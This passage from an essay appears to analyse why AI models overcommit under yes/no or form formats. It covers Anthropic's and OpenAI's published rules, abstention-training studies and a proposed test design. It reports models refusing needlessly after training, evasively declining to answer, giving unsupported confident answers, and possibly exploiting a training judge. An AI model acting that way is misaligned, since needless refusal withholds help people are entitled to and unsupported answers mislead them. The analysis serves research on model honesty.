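Anthropic keeps older versions of its prompts online, which show when it added the rule. The January 2026 version of *Claude Opus 4.5 system prompts* (2026) and the February version of *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) don't contain it. Anthropic introduced the rule with Opus 4.7, then included it in *Claude Fable 5 system prompts* (2026), *Claude Fable 5.1 system prompts* (2026) and *Claude Opus 5 system prompts* (2026). By 30 October it had also added the rule to the prompt for the older Opus 4.6. *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026), which covers a fast model for quick questions, still lacked it in November.

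The last column of the table shows which prompts tell Claude to keep disclaimers and caveats brief.

| Claude model | Date of prompt | Rule on short answers | Instruction to keep caveats brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 January 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Present | Present |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Present | Absent |
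| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Present | Present |
| Opus 4.6 | 9 November 2026 | Present | Absent |
| Opus 5 | 9 November 2026 | Present | Present |
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 November 2026 | Absent | Absent |

Anthropic reworded the rule for Fable 5. Claude should now treat moral and political questions as sincere and answer them substantively, however people phrase them, but this charitable reading "applies to the topic, not every requested format". Fable 5.1 should, however, always comply when a user asks it to avoid bullet points, headers or bold text. The difference makes sense because a yes/no limit often changes what an answer claims, while removing bullet points rarely does.

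The rule permits Claude to decline to give a short answer but doesn't require it to. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to Claude's published system prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, so a developer whose program checks backups would have to write a similar rule. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports that Claude also receives instructions about tools and features that the published prompts leave out.

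A backup log with a missing entry is neither complex nor contested, so the rule doesn't clearly cover it. Another instruction in the Fable 5.1 prompt comes closer to covering it. Under that instruction, Claude may give a specific figure, name or fact it can't verify if it admits this, but it should say it doesn't know, instead of guessing, if it has no real basis for an answer. Under the November prompt for Opus 5, Claude should admit when it isn't certain of something it recalls, but that prompt has no equivalent instruction about guessing.

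### Answering before asking

Anthropic generally wants Claude to answer before it asks for clarification. Under the November prompt for Opus 4.6, if Claude is drafting a question about scope, format or interpretation, it should instead pick the most plausible reading, answer, and briefly note the assumption at the end. It should ask first only when it can't answer without the missing information.

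For the patient with two medicines, this favours answering "Yes, unless you have a stomach ulcer" over asking "Do you have a stomach ulcer?" The earlier comparison gave the same ranking. Putting the assumption at the end is safe in a reply this short, but in a longer one the patient might stop reading before reaching it.

Children's medicines are an exception. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to ask for the child's age and weight if a parent gives neither. If Claude can't find the product's label, it should direct the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a dose from memory. A parent who demands "just the number" may therefore not get one. Anthropic reasons that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. It has decided in advance that the risk of a wrong dose outweighs the inconvenience of an unanswered question, so Claude doesn't have to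 weigh the two in each conversation.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which it describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI makes faithfulness the foundation and says that models should serve what people value, ordinarily treating instructions as the clearest signal of it.

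A format demand is an instruction, so a model following these values should have a strong presumption in favour of complying. But an instruction can conflict with the intent behind it. An administrator who asks whether the backup finished, "yes or no", presumably wants to know whether a good copy exists. If the model is only 55% confident, a bare "yes" follows the instruction but could lead the administrator to wipe a disk that has no good copy. A qualified answer also better serves honesty and human agency, because the administrator can't make an informed choice without knowing about the gap in the log.

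OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. This leaves the model to weigh the values itself, whereas Anthropic's rule explicitly mentions yes/no answers. A general principle can cover the backup log case, which Anthropic's rule arguably doesn't, but a specific rule makes it easier for outsiders to check whether the model behaves as its developer intended.

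### Is declining a short answer evasive?

Almost any question is complex to somebody, so a model could use Anthropic's rule to avoid answering whenever an answer might cause trouble. It could do so without saying anything false, as a politician can by replying "It's more complicated than that."

The rule doesn't excuse Claude from answering, though. Anthropic tells Opus 5 to decline a request only if helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm, and answering a hard moral question rarely does. Claude can therefore decline to give a short answer but should still give a longer one. In its constitution, a longer document about the values it wants Claude to have, Anthropic also asks for calibrated confidence and warns against vague answers given to avoid controversy.

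A useful test is whether the same reply would fit a completely different question. "This is a complex issue with many perspectives" would fit thousands. For the trolley problem, "It depends on whether you may cause one death to prevent five" is only four words longer and tells the reader what the disagreement is about.

A harder problem is that the yes/no rule doesn't, on its own, distinguish a disputed claim from an uncertain one. Some people dispute that astronauts landed on the Moon, but the evidence is overwhelming, so "yes" is a good answer. Declining to say so would suggest doubt that the evidence doesn't support. Opus 5's November prompt addresses this by telling Claude to state settled facts and broad consensus plainly, and to withhold its own verdict only on what is genuinely contested.

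Claude may also withhold an answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. Anthropic lets it keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself, either to avoid influencing people or because sharing them seems inappropriate. The policy is defensible, but the reply should give the actual reason. If Claude is following this policy, it can honestly say "I'd rather not take a side." Saying "The evidence is evenly balanced" makes a factual claim, which is false if the evidence favours one side.

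### Overriding someone who wants a guess

A competent adult who asks for a one-word guess knows what they are asking for, and a model that replies with a paragraph about uncertainty treats them as if they didn't. This objection is strongest when the person bears the risk of a mistake and can easily ignore the answer.

When the requested format leaves no room for uncertainty, the model should usually guess, because the person already knows that the answer is uncertain. Anthropic's guidance supports this, since Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 should all treat users as capable adults unless Claude suspects the user is a minor. The rule on short answers is also optional, so Claude doesn't break it by complying with the user's request.

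The objection is weaker when somebody else bears the risk. A parent can accept a rough guess about their own headache tablets, but a child who gets the wrong dose hasn't agreed to that risk. An administrator may be willing to risk a disk that holds other people's files. In such cases, respecting the person's choice doesn't settle whether the model should go along with it.

Anthropic's instruction on legal and financial questions is harder to defend against this objection. When someone asks whether to make a trade, for example, Claude should give the facts they need to make an informed decision instead of a confident recommendation. This protects people who would follow a recommendation blindly. But someone who asks, "Sell or hold? I know you're guessing," already has the warning the instruction is meant to provide. Claude could answer, "Hold, but that's a guess," which arguably satisfies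 both the user and the instruction because it isn't a confident recommendation.

### Treating political sides alike

A model could answer "yes" when asked whether one party's leader lied, then call the same question about a rival "complex". Each reply might look reasonable by itself, so a user who saw only one wouldn't notice the bias.

In its November prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic tells Claude to treat politicians and parties on every side with the same willingness to answer, effort and tone, and to vary its answers only where the facts differ. When a user asks for a judgment, such as whether a politician is right, Claude should give the arguments in full and then the strongest arguments on the other side in a few sentences. It may still decline to give a yes/no verdict on a contested question.

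Counting how often a model declines isn't enough to check whether it follows this rule. Suppose a researcher asks 100 yes/no questions about each of two parties. For the first party, 80 questions concern recorded facts, such as how its members voted, and 20 ask for contested judgments. The questions about the second party are split evenly between the two kinds. A model that answers every factual question and declines every contested one will decline 20% of the time for the first party and 50% for the second, even though it applies the same standard to both. A difference in rates is good evidence of bias only if the questions match.

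A model might also decline equally often for both parties but treat them differently when it does answer, giving a sympathetic explanation for one and a list of scandals for the other. This is presumably why Anthropic mentions effort and tone as well as willingness to answer.

Claude must still decide which questions count as contested under the rule, and people on different sides often disagree about that too. No wording of the rule can remove this problem. But a reply that states the relevant facts, instead of just saying "That's too complex for a yes or no", at least lets the reader judge whether Claude classified the question fairly.

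Anthropic restricts the format of voting advice. Opus 5 can name candidates or positions that match a user's views, but it shouldn't name a party, even if the user asks which one fits them. The user's own party or ideology should inform the answer but not determine it. The restriction is more even-handed because it applies to every user, but it prevents Opus 5 from giving the one-word answer that some users want.

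### Caveats that bury the answer

A caveat is useful only if the reader notices it. Clinicians dismiss most software warnings about drug interactions, and users may learn to skip a model's caveats in the same way. Hedging can also make people reject good answers, as it did in the experiment on referential uncertainty described earlier.

Anthropic partly addresses this problem by instructing Opus 4.7, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to keep caveats brief and spend most of a response on the main answer. Willison notes that this instruction was added between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Opus 5 prompt also discourages stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat", which add length but no information.

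A model can usually follow both this rule and the one that lets Claude decline a short answer, though the two may seem to conflict. For example, "Yes, unless you have a stomach ulcer" departs from a one-word format by adding a six-word caveat. The caveat is part of the main answer because "yes" alone would be wrong for some patients. A general reminder to consult a doctor is much easier to cut. The same test applies to Anthropic's requirement that Claude say it isn't a lawyer or financial adviser. That disclaimer is true of every legal and financial answer, so it can't help a user tell a well-supported answer from a guess.

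Pressure to be concise could still do harm. Most models in the Phare benchmark became worse at rejecting false premises when told to be brief, although the benchmark's instructions were often stricter than Anthropic's. Developers who tell a model to keep answers short should test whether it still corrects false premises in questions.

Fable 5.1 can also spread an answer over several messages and tell the user there is more to come. This works for background information, but delaying the condition about ulcers would be dangerous, because a patient who reads "Yes" may take both medicines before asking anything else.

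### When the user insists

A user who gets a qualified answer may repeat the demand for "just yes or no." Anthropic's prompts include instructions for handling several other kinds of repeated request. For example, once Fable 5.1 has declined to reproduce a song's lyrics, it should keep declining narrower or reworded versions of the request for the rest of the conversation. The rule on short answers includes no such instruction, so Claude is free to give in.

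That flexibility is sensible, because the first reply changes what the user knows. Suppose the model tells the administrator that the log has no completion entry, and the administrator replies, "I understand. Which is more likely?" The model can then answer "Yes, slightly" without misleading anyone. Declining again would only withhold a guess that the administrator has asked for and knows how to interpret.

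Agreeing to use the requested format shouldn't change the model's confidence. The log hasn't changed, so the probability that the backup finished is still 0.55. If the model goes from "The log doesn't show" to "Yes", the administrator may reasonably conclude that it has found new evidence. The model can avoid this by answering "Still a guess, but yes".

There is some reason to worry that models don't distinguish evidence from pressure by the user. In Parikh's study of personal decisions, models agreed more often when users wrote that they had already settled on an option, although this gave the models no new evidence about which option was better. Parikh tested single messages, so the result doesn't show how models respond when a user keeps pushing. Anthropic tells Claude not to become increasingly submissive when a user is abusive, which should discourage it from changing its answer because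 the user is angry.

A user's insistence on a short answer is a weaker reason to give one when other people will see the answer. In a screenshot attack, the user knows that the model had to choose between two words, but the people who see the image may not. The user can also crop out an explanation given earlier in the conversation. If the model does give a short answer to a contested question, it should therefore put the qualification in the same sentence, where it is harder to remove.

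## How the behaviour could be trained

The easiest way to stop a model overcommitting would be to tell it the penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. Under their scoring rule, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining scores zero. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and about 99% for λ = 100. This would require no further training if the model could already estimate its chance of being right and follow the rule.

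### Telling the model the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, and let them answer or abstain. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models kept answering almost everything, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

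The researchers then discarded every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, instead of letting the models decide when to abstain. With penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of all ten models on the hard questions. The researchers conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. That conclusion seems generous for these questions, because Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence and accuracy differed by about 50 points on average. Abstaining every time would have earned a score of zero, and all ten models still scored below that.

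*Honesty over Accuracy* reports much the same for 11 slightly older models. None of them abstained on any of 1,273 medical exam questions, even with a penalty of 100. On an ambiguous salary problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong figure. On harder science questions, some models did abstain more when the penalty was larger. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% with the largest.

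Splitting the task into steps may help. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how their responses to multiple-choice questions would be scored. According to the summary in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the models refused more often as the penalty for wrong answers grew, though not by the right amount, and they made better decisions about when to refuse if they worked out an answer, estimated their confidence and weighed the scores in separate steps.

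Small models can fail to follow a confidence threshold even when they're told how likely their answer is to be correct, so poor self-knowledge isn't the only obstacle. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the November 2026 study in which naming an abstention reply mattered far more than the threshold, also gave 12 versions of small open models this probability, leaving them only to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it exactly. Asking them for a brief reply also cut abstention from 20% to 9% at a threshold of 0.75.

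The commercial models in these studies are about a year old or older, and newer ones may follow a stated penalty better. But a developer can't assume they do, and a prompt that works in one format may fail in another.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Early attempts at training relied on *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on chosen examples. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to guess, because every example contains an answer whether or not the model knows it. Their remedy has three steps:

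1. Ask the model every question in the training set.
2. Add "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model got the question right, and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on the labelled answers.

On three sets of unanswerable questions, the resulting models refused 87% to 99% of the time, while the original models refused at most 28% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. However, a model that refused everything would have scored 100% on those three sets.

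Later work suggests that this was a real danger. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built their own version of the method. They asked a model each factual question 256 times and changed the target to "I don't know" if it never answered correctly. After this training, the model abstained on 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, although it had solved 83% of them before. The survey by Wen and colleagues also cites studies in which fine-tuning caused needless refusals, and conflicting findings on whether the ability to abstain transfers between subjects.

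### Separate rewards for abstentions and errors

In reinforcement learning, the model tries a question several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Wei and colleagues instead gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

The method compares each attempt with the average of its group. Suppose a model makes four attempts, of which three are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is −0.75, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better than average and becomes more likely. If two attempts are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is +0.25, so abstaining becomes less likely. A reward that gave −1 to everything except a correct answer would give all four attempts in the first group the same score, so the model would learn nothing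 from them.

With web pages to consult, a Llama model trained this way gave wrong answers to 19.4% of questions on a factual benchmark, down from 43.5%. Its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, so it wasn't just refusing more. Wrong answers also fell from 39.8% to 16.5% on questions that name the candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", which are close to a forced choice. This was mostly because the model got more of them right.

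This reward would not fix the backup example, though. If the model gives a 0.55 chance that the backup finished, "yes" earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, which still beats abstaining. A larger penalty is needed. *Honesty over Accuracy* makes the penalty adjustable and calls the method *reinforced hesitation*. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on hard mathematics problems for each value of λ:

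| Penalty λ | Expected reward for "yes" at 0.55 | Correct answers | "I don't know" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | −0.35 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | −1.70 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | −3.95 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

The second column applies each penalty to the backup question, and the other columns show the study's results. A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors but reduced correct answers by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of errors but reduced correct answers by 19 points, which would make sense only where mistakes are very harmful.

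A single model that adjusted to the penalty stated in the prompt would be more convenient. When the researchers trained a model to do this, its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also score the confidence that a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

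*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The second term is zero when *q* = *p*, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its confidence honestly. The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right. In the backup example, "yes" with a stated confidence of 0.55 gets an average reward of 0.3025, and "no" with 0.45 gets 0.2025. "Yes" with a confidence of 0.99 gets only 0.109.

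Forecasters often use a logarithmic penalty, which also rewards honest probabilities, but using it here can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest one. The honest "yes" at 0.55 would receive about −0.14 on average, while an answer the model was sure was wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, would receive exactly 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty avoids this problem.

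To create uncertainty, they took questions that require two paragraphs of evidence and removed one, both or neither of those paragraphs. On these questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 37 points after ordinary reinforcement learning and 3 points after training with the new reward. Accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On other datasets, the gap with the new reward was 21 points, which is still large but smaller than the 46 points with ordinary training.

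If a model states its confidence, software can withhold answers that fall below a threshold. The same model can then be used for every penalty on wrong answers, whereas reinforced hesitation needs a separate model for each. *Honesty over Accuracy* compared the two approaches on its mathematics problems. They did about equally well when wrong answers carried no penalty. At a penalty of 10, both gave wrong answers less than 3% of the time, but reinforced hesitation got 62.9% right and the confidence method 42.7%.

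Neither approach solves the format problem by itself, because a strict format may leave no room for a number or for "I don't know".

### A proposal for training across formats

Training may make overcommitment worse if it ignores whether the format allows an honest reply. *Honesty over Accuracy* ran a short warm-up to teach its mathematics models the output format before training them to abstain. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a malformed one. This is sensible when the format always allows an honest reply, as it did in that study. But if the same reward were applied to a yes/no question, an honest reply such as "The log doesn't show" would earn −1, while a wrong guess would earn 0. A model would learn that breaking the format is worse than being wrong, which is close to what Usman suspects happens in ordinary post-training.

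A model trained to abstain in one format can also stop abstaining in another. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports fine-tuning an open model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain according to a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the trained model answered 1% of questions. When the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%. Training on more thresholds made its decisions more orderly, but adding the same sentence still disrupted them.

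The design below is a proposal, and no known study has tested it as a whole. It pairs each question with several formats and several versions of the evidence, so that the model has to look at both. The versions are cheap to make, since deleting one line from a complete log removes the evidence, much as Damani and colleagues removed paragraphs. For "Did the backup finish?", the target replies might be:

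| Log | "Yes or no?" | "Yes, no or unknown?" | Form that accepts only "finished" or "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at 2:31 | "Yes" | "Yes" | "finished" |
| Aborted at 2:20 | "No" | "No" | "failed" |
| No completion entry | "The log doesn't show." | "Unknown" | Structured refusal: no completion entry |
| No backup ran | "No backup ran." | "No backup ran." | Structured refusal: no backup ran |

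Another set of examples would add "I know the log is incomplete, so just guess" to the user's request. The target for the third log would then be "Yes", because the user already knows that the answer is a guess.

The reward could work as follows, though a developer would have to tune the numbers:

- **+1** for the target reply or an equivalent one.
- **0** for an honest reply in a less suitable format, such as a sentence when "unknown" was available.
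- **−0.5** for declining or changing the format when the log settles the question.
- **−2** for a wrong answer, or for one that the log doesn't support.

Suppose the model isn't sure whether the log settles the question, but would answer correctly if it does. Let *s* be the probability that the log settles it. Answering scores *s* − 2(1 − *s*) on average, and the honest alternative scores (1 − *s*) − 0.5*s*. Answering is better when *s* is above two-thirds.

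An unsupported answer loses 2 points even if it is true. If 80% of backups with incomplete logs finished, a grader that checked only the outcome would give a bare "yes" an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, and the model would learn to guess. The developer has to decide how much evidence counts as support, which depends on the stakes.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) rewarded a small model both for abstaining on questions it couldn't resolve from the information given and for correctly clarifying the problem. The model got better at both and still did well on answerable questions. This is the closest tested equivalent of rewarding a brief renegotiation, although the obstacle in that study was insufficient information, not the answer format.

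The other result is less encouraging. Wei and colleagues tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had seemed unable to answer before training. The model's score (correct answers minus wrong ones) fell from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They attribute the drop to labels that went out of date as the model improved. A missing log entry stays missing throughout training, so outdated labels should be less of a problem for the proposal, but only an experiment could confirm this.

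### How the training could go wrong

The most obvious risk is blanket refusal. With a penalty of 20, a reinforced-hesitation model for logic puzzles stopped answering. With a penalty of 10, another model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles early in training but on only about 10% later. A developer who stopped training too soon could have ended up with a model that rarely answered even easy puzzles.

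The deduction for needless refusals is meant to prevent this, but it works only if enough of the questions can be answered from the log. If half can, a model that always declines scores 0.25 on average, while one that tells the two cases apart scores 1. If only a tenth can, always declining scores 0.85, and the model gains little by reading the log. The developer should therefore pair each incomplete log with a complete one, keeping the question and format the same. Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that needless refusals fall if the developer trains only a small set of added parameters, or trains on preference pairs that favour answering when the model knows the answer and refusing when it doesn't.

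A model might instead learn to attach a caveat to everything. "Yes, though logs can be wrong" answers the question correctly, so a lenient grader would give it full marks. To prevent this, the training set needs examples where the logs are complete, the user requests one word, and only "Yes" earns the full point. A caveat that wouldn't change what the reader does should lose a small amount, perhaps 0.25. The confidence reward also discourages excessive doubt. If an answer has a 0.99 chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.6 loses an average of (0.99 − 0.6)² ≈ 0.15 points compared with stating 0.99.

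Some honest replies would break the programs that read them, so the training system could pass each output to a real parser. "Unknown" would earn full credit wherever the schema allows it. A structured refusal would earn full credit only where the schema has no suitable value, and an unstructured sentence sent to a program would earn none. Every structured refusal should use the same fields, because developers can't write code for a format that varies from model to model.

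None of this helps if constrained decoding allows only "finished" and "failed". Every attempt at an incomplete log would then lose 2 points, so a method that compares attempts within a group would have no difference in score to learn from. Those examples don't belong in the training set until someone fixes the schema.

Training will also produce more confident answers if graders prefer them, whatever the reward is meant to encourage. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that overconfidence on multiple-choice questions was about 9 points higher after preference training than just before it, in all four model families it examined. This doesn't prove that the preferences favoured confidence, but it is a reason to check whether they did.

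In the proposed design, the grader should be shown whether the log settles the question and which replies are acceptable, so that it never has to judge which reply sounds better. It should also have to reject fluent but unsupported answers in a set of test pairs before training starts. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses different AI judges for training and evaluation, which is a useful precaution because a model then can't score well just by exploiting the judge used in training.

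A simple program isn't necessarily a safer grader than an AI judge. When Wei and colleagues replaced their AI judge with fixed rules, the model's wrong answers fell to 3.6%, but its overall score was −3.6, which by their definition means it got almost nothing right and abstained about 96% of the time. The rules probably rejected correct answers with unexpected wording, which would make abstaining score better than trying to answer. Fixed rules work for one-word answers such as "unknown" and "finished", but full-sentence answers need a grader that can recognise a paraphrase.

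The hardest problem may be getting the behaviour to carry over to new subjects and formats. Encouragingly, the model that Wei and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions also made fewer errors on three others, and it abstained only 2.7% of the time on school mathematics. But the confidence reward was much less accurate outside its training data, and a single request for brevity undid OLMo's training.

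Backup logs alone would therefore be a poor training set. The same pairs could also come from medical notes, contracts, invoices and support tickets. Each format demand should be worded in many ways, including requests for brevity that never mention yes or no. The developer should also keep at least one subject and one format out of training. If the model abstains properly on yes/no questions but invents a value the first time it fills in an unfamiliar form, it has probably learned which words to use with which prompt, and the next round of training needs more varied forms.

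## How to measure overcommitment caused by format

When a model invents a value in an unfamiliar form, the form may have caused it, or the model may invent values whenever evidence is missing. To distinguish these explanations, a test must keep the question and evidence fixed and change only the format.

### Three versions of each question

The test has three *arms*, a term from clinical trials for groups that differ only in their treatment. Usman used this structure for machine-readable forms, but it works for any format demand. For a backup log with no completion entry, the arms could be:

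| Arm | Instruction | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Did the backup finish? Answer in a sentence or two." | "The log doesn't show." |
| Restricted, with an escape option | "Answer yes, no or unknown." | "Unknown" |
| Restricted, without an escape option | "Answer yes or no." | "The log doesn't show," which breaks the format |

The prose arm shows how the model answers when the format doesn't restrict it. Without it, nobody could tell whether a model that answers "yes" to the yes/no version would have said the same in its own words.

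The escape arm shows whether offering "unknown" as an answer would solve the problem. It should if unsupported answers become common only when "unknown" is removed from the list. If they are already common with "unknown" on the list, the developer needs a different model or format.

The arm without an escape option tests how the model responds to a demand that people often make. Software shouldn't enforce the format in this arm, because the result would reflect the software rather than the model's behavior.

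Each arm also needs answerable controls, such as the same question about a complete log. Otherwise, a model that always declines would get a perfect score.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test without controls could be. The researchers wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research papers and gave models two versions of each, one with the correct answer listed and one with a wrong answer in its place. Models could abstain in both versions. ChatGPT Astra abstained about 74% of the time when no listed answer was correct, but also 63% of the time when the correct answer was there, so the first figure alone would make its judgment look better than it was. Across the eight models, removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average.

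Astra's caution may have been justified, though. The models had to answer without seeing the papers, so Astra may have abstained because it didn't know. It also had the highest overall score of the eight models. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates questions a model answers correctly, answerable questions it gets wrong, and unanswerable questions. Only questions the model can answer correctly make good controls for a format test. The prompt should therefore contain all the evidence, and the researcher should check in a separate prose run that the model gets the answer right.

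### The scores

Let *U* be the share of unanswerable items in an arm that get an unsupported answer. The main score is

format effect = *U*(no escape) − *U*(prose)

A positive score means that the restricted format made unsupported answers more common. Three other scores help to explain it:

- **Escape use** is the share of unanswerable items in the escape arm for which the model picks the escape option.
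- **Needless departures** are answerable items on which the model declines, picks the escape option or changes the format. The score is their share of all answerable items in an arm.
- **Unreadable outputs** are replies that the receiving program can't interpret, whether or not they are honest.

It is best to report these scores separately, because a model could avoid every unsupported answer by writing a paragraph each time, and only the last two scores would show the downside.

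### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests two models on 100 unanswerable items and 100 answerable controls in each arm. All the numbers below are invented. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the results could vary with a different sample of similar items.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers, prose | 70% (60–78) | 5% (2–11) |
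| Unsupported answers, with escape | 72% (63–80) | 10% (6–17) |
| Unsupported answers, no escape | 85% (77–91) | 80% (71–87) |
| **Format effect** | **15 points (6–24)** | **75 points (66–84)** |
| Escape use | 27% (19–36) | 88% (80–93) |
| Needless departures, with escape | 3% (1–8) | 4% (2–10) |
| Unreadable outputs on unanswerable items, no escape | 15% (9–23) | 20% (13–29) |

The format effect helps explain why a model overcommits, but it doesn't show which model is safer. Across the three arms, Model A gives unsupported answers 76% of the time and Model B 32%, but Model B's format effect is five times as large. A developer who chose the model with the smaller format effect would get more unsupported answers.

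The two models need different repairs. Adding an "unknown" option would reduce Model B's unsupported answers from 80% to 10%, though it would also cause a few needless departures. The same change would reduce Model A's unsupported answers only from 85% to 72%.

Model A's format effect is also small partly because 70% of its prose answers were already unsupported, so the effect could not have exceeded 30 points. Most of the open models in PhantomFill had this problem. It therefore helps to measure how often the format changed an honest answer into an unsupported one. Suppose this happened on 20 of the 30 items that Model A handled honestly in prose, and on 76 of Model B's 95. The rates are 67% (49–81) and 80% (71–87). These intervals overlap, so the data don't clearly show that the format changes Model B's honest answers more often than Model A's.

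The interval for the format effect should take account of the fact that the same items appear in both arms. Suppose that Model A gave an unsupported answer to 20 items only in the restricted format and to 5 only in prose. The standard error, in percentage points, is then

√(20 + 5 − (20 − 5)²/100) ≈ 4.8

and the interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 4.8, or about 6 to 24. Treating the arms as separate samples would give a wider interval, about 4 to 26. If the researcher asks each question several times, a *bootstrap* is simpler. Wilcox and colleagues drew questions at random with replacement 10,000 times, kept all of a question's responses together, and recalculated the result each time.

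### Several wordings in every arm

These intervals don't cover variation in the wording of the prompt, which can matter much more than the choice of items. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, 2026) tested the effect of wording with recordings of people reading neutral sentences, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks," with one hand in cold or warm water. Seven models had to rate the speaker's pain from a transcript alone. The transcripts contained no information about pain, so the models should have abstained.

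With ordinary prompts, six of the seven models abstained at least 99% of the time. The researchers then tried three wordings that added pressure from authority, for example by saying that a doctor needed a number immediately. GPT-5.2 abstained 18% of the time with one wording and 100% with another. Claude Haiku 4.5's abstention rate ranged from 29% to 100%.

A researcher who had used only the wording that produced 18% would have calculated an interval of about 10% to 30% from the 51 transcripts, far below the 100% that another wording produced. All the prompts asked for the same JSON, which accepted null and had a field for abstaining, so the wording caused these differences, not the format.

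Pochampally's DelegationBench tested ten models on whether an AI agent should go ahead with an action in 48 scenarios, using five equivalent formats: the original list of four options, the same list in a balanced order, a concise version, a version written like a policy, and an open question. Across formats, the largest change in how often a model chose to act ranged from 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B.

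For eight of the ten models, the largest change came from the policy version, which still listed four options. Rewording the list therefore affected these models more than removing it. A researcher who compared one list with one open question could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of format. The 52.5-point shift also does not measure overcommitment, because choosing to act can be right or wrong.

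A format effect of 15 points means little if rewording the prose prompt moves the result by 20. Each arm should therefore use at least three wordings of its prompt, and the researcher should report the range of results across them as well as the average.

Some format effects are close to zero. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) measured how far emotional stories shifted models' decisions to approve or deny requests. Replacing a JSON form with free text changed that shift by only 0.2 percentage points. The study did not measure unsupported answers, and a format that hardly affects one behaviour can strongly affect another.

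### What prose tests have found

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the most extensive test of abstention, can't measure the effect of format because it never puts the same question in different formats. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets that cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear requests. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. Most of the datasets let models answer freely, and a few use multiple-choice or true/false questions.

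Its most surprising result is that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the standard models from which developers had made them:

| Model | Correct answers | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

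One question was about how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall but left out the ladder's length. The s1.1 model identified the missing length, tried several possible values, and then chose one of the listed answers anyway.

The format may explain part of this drop. After s1.1 finished reasoning, the researchers added "Final Answer:" and had it continue from there. The standard models didn't face this mild format demand.

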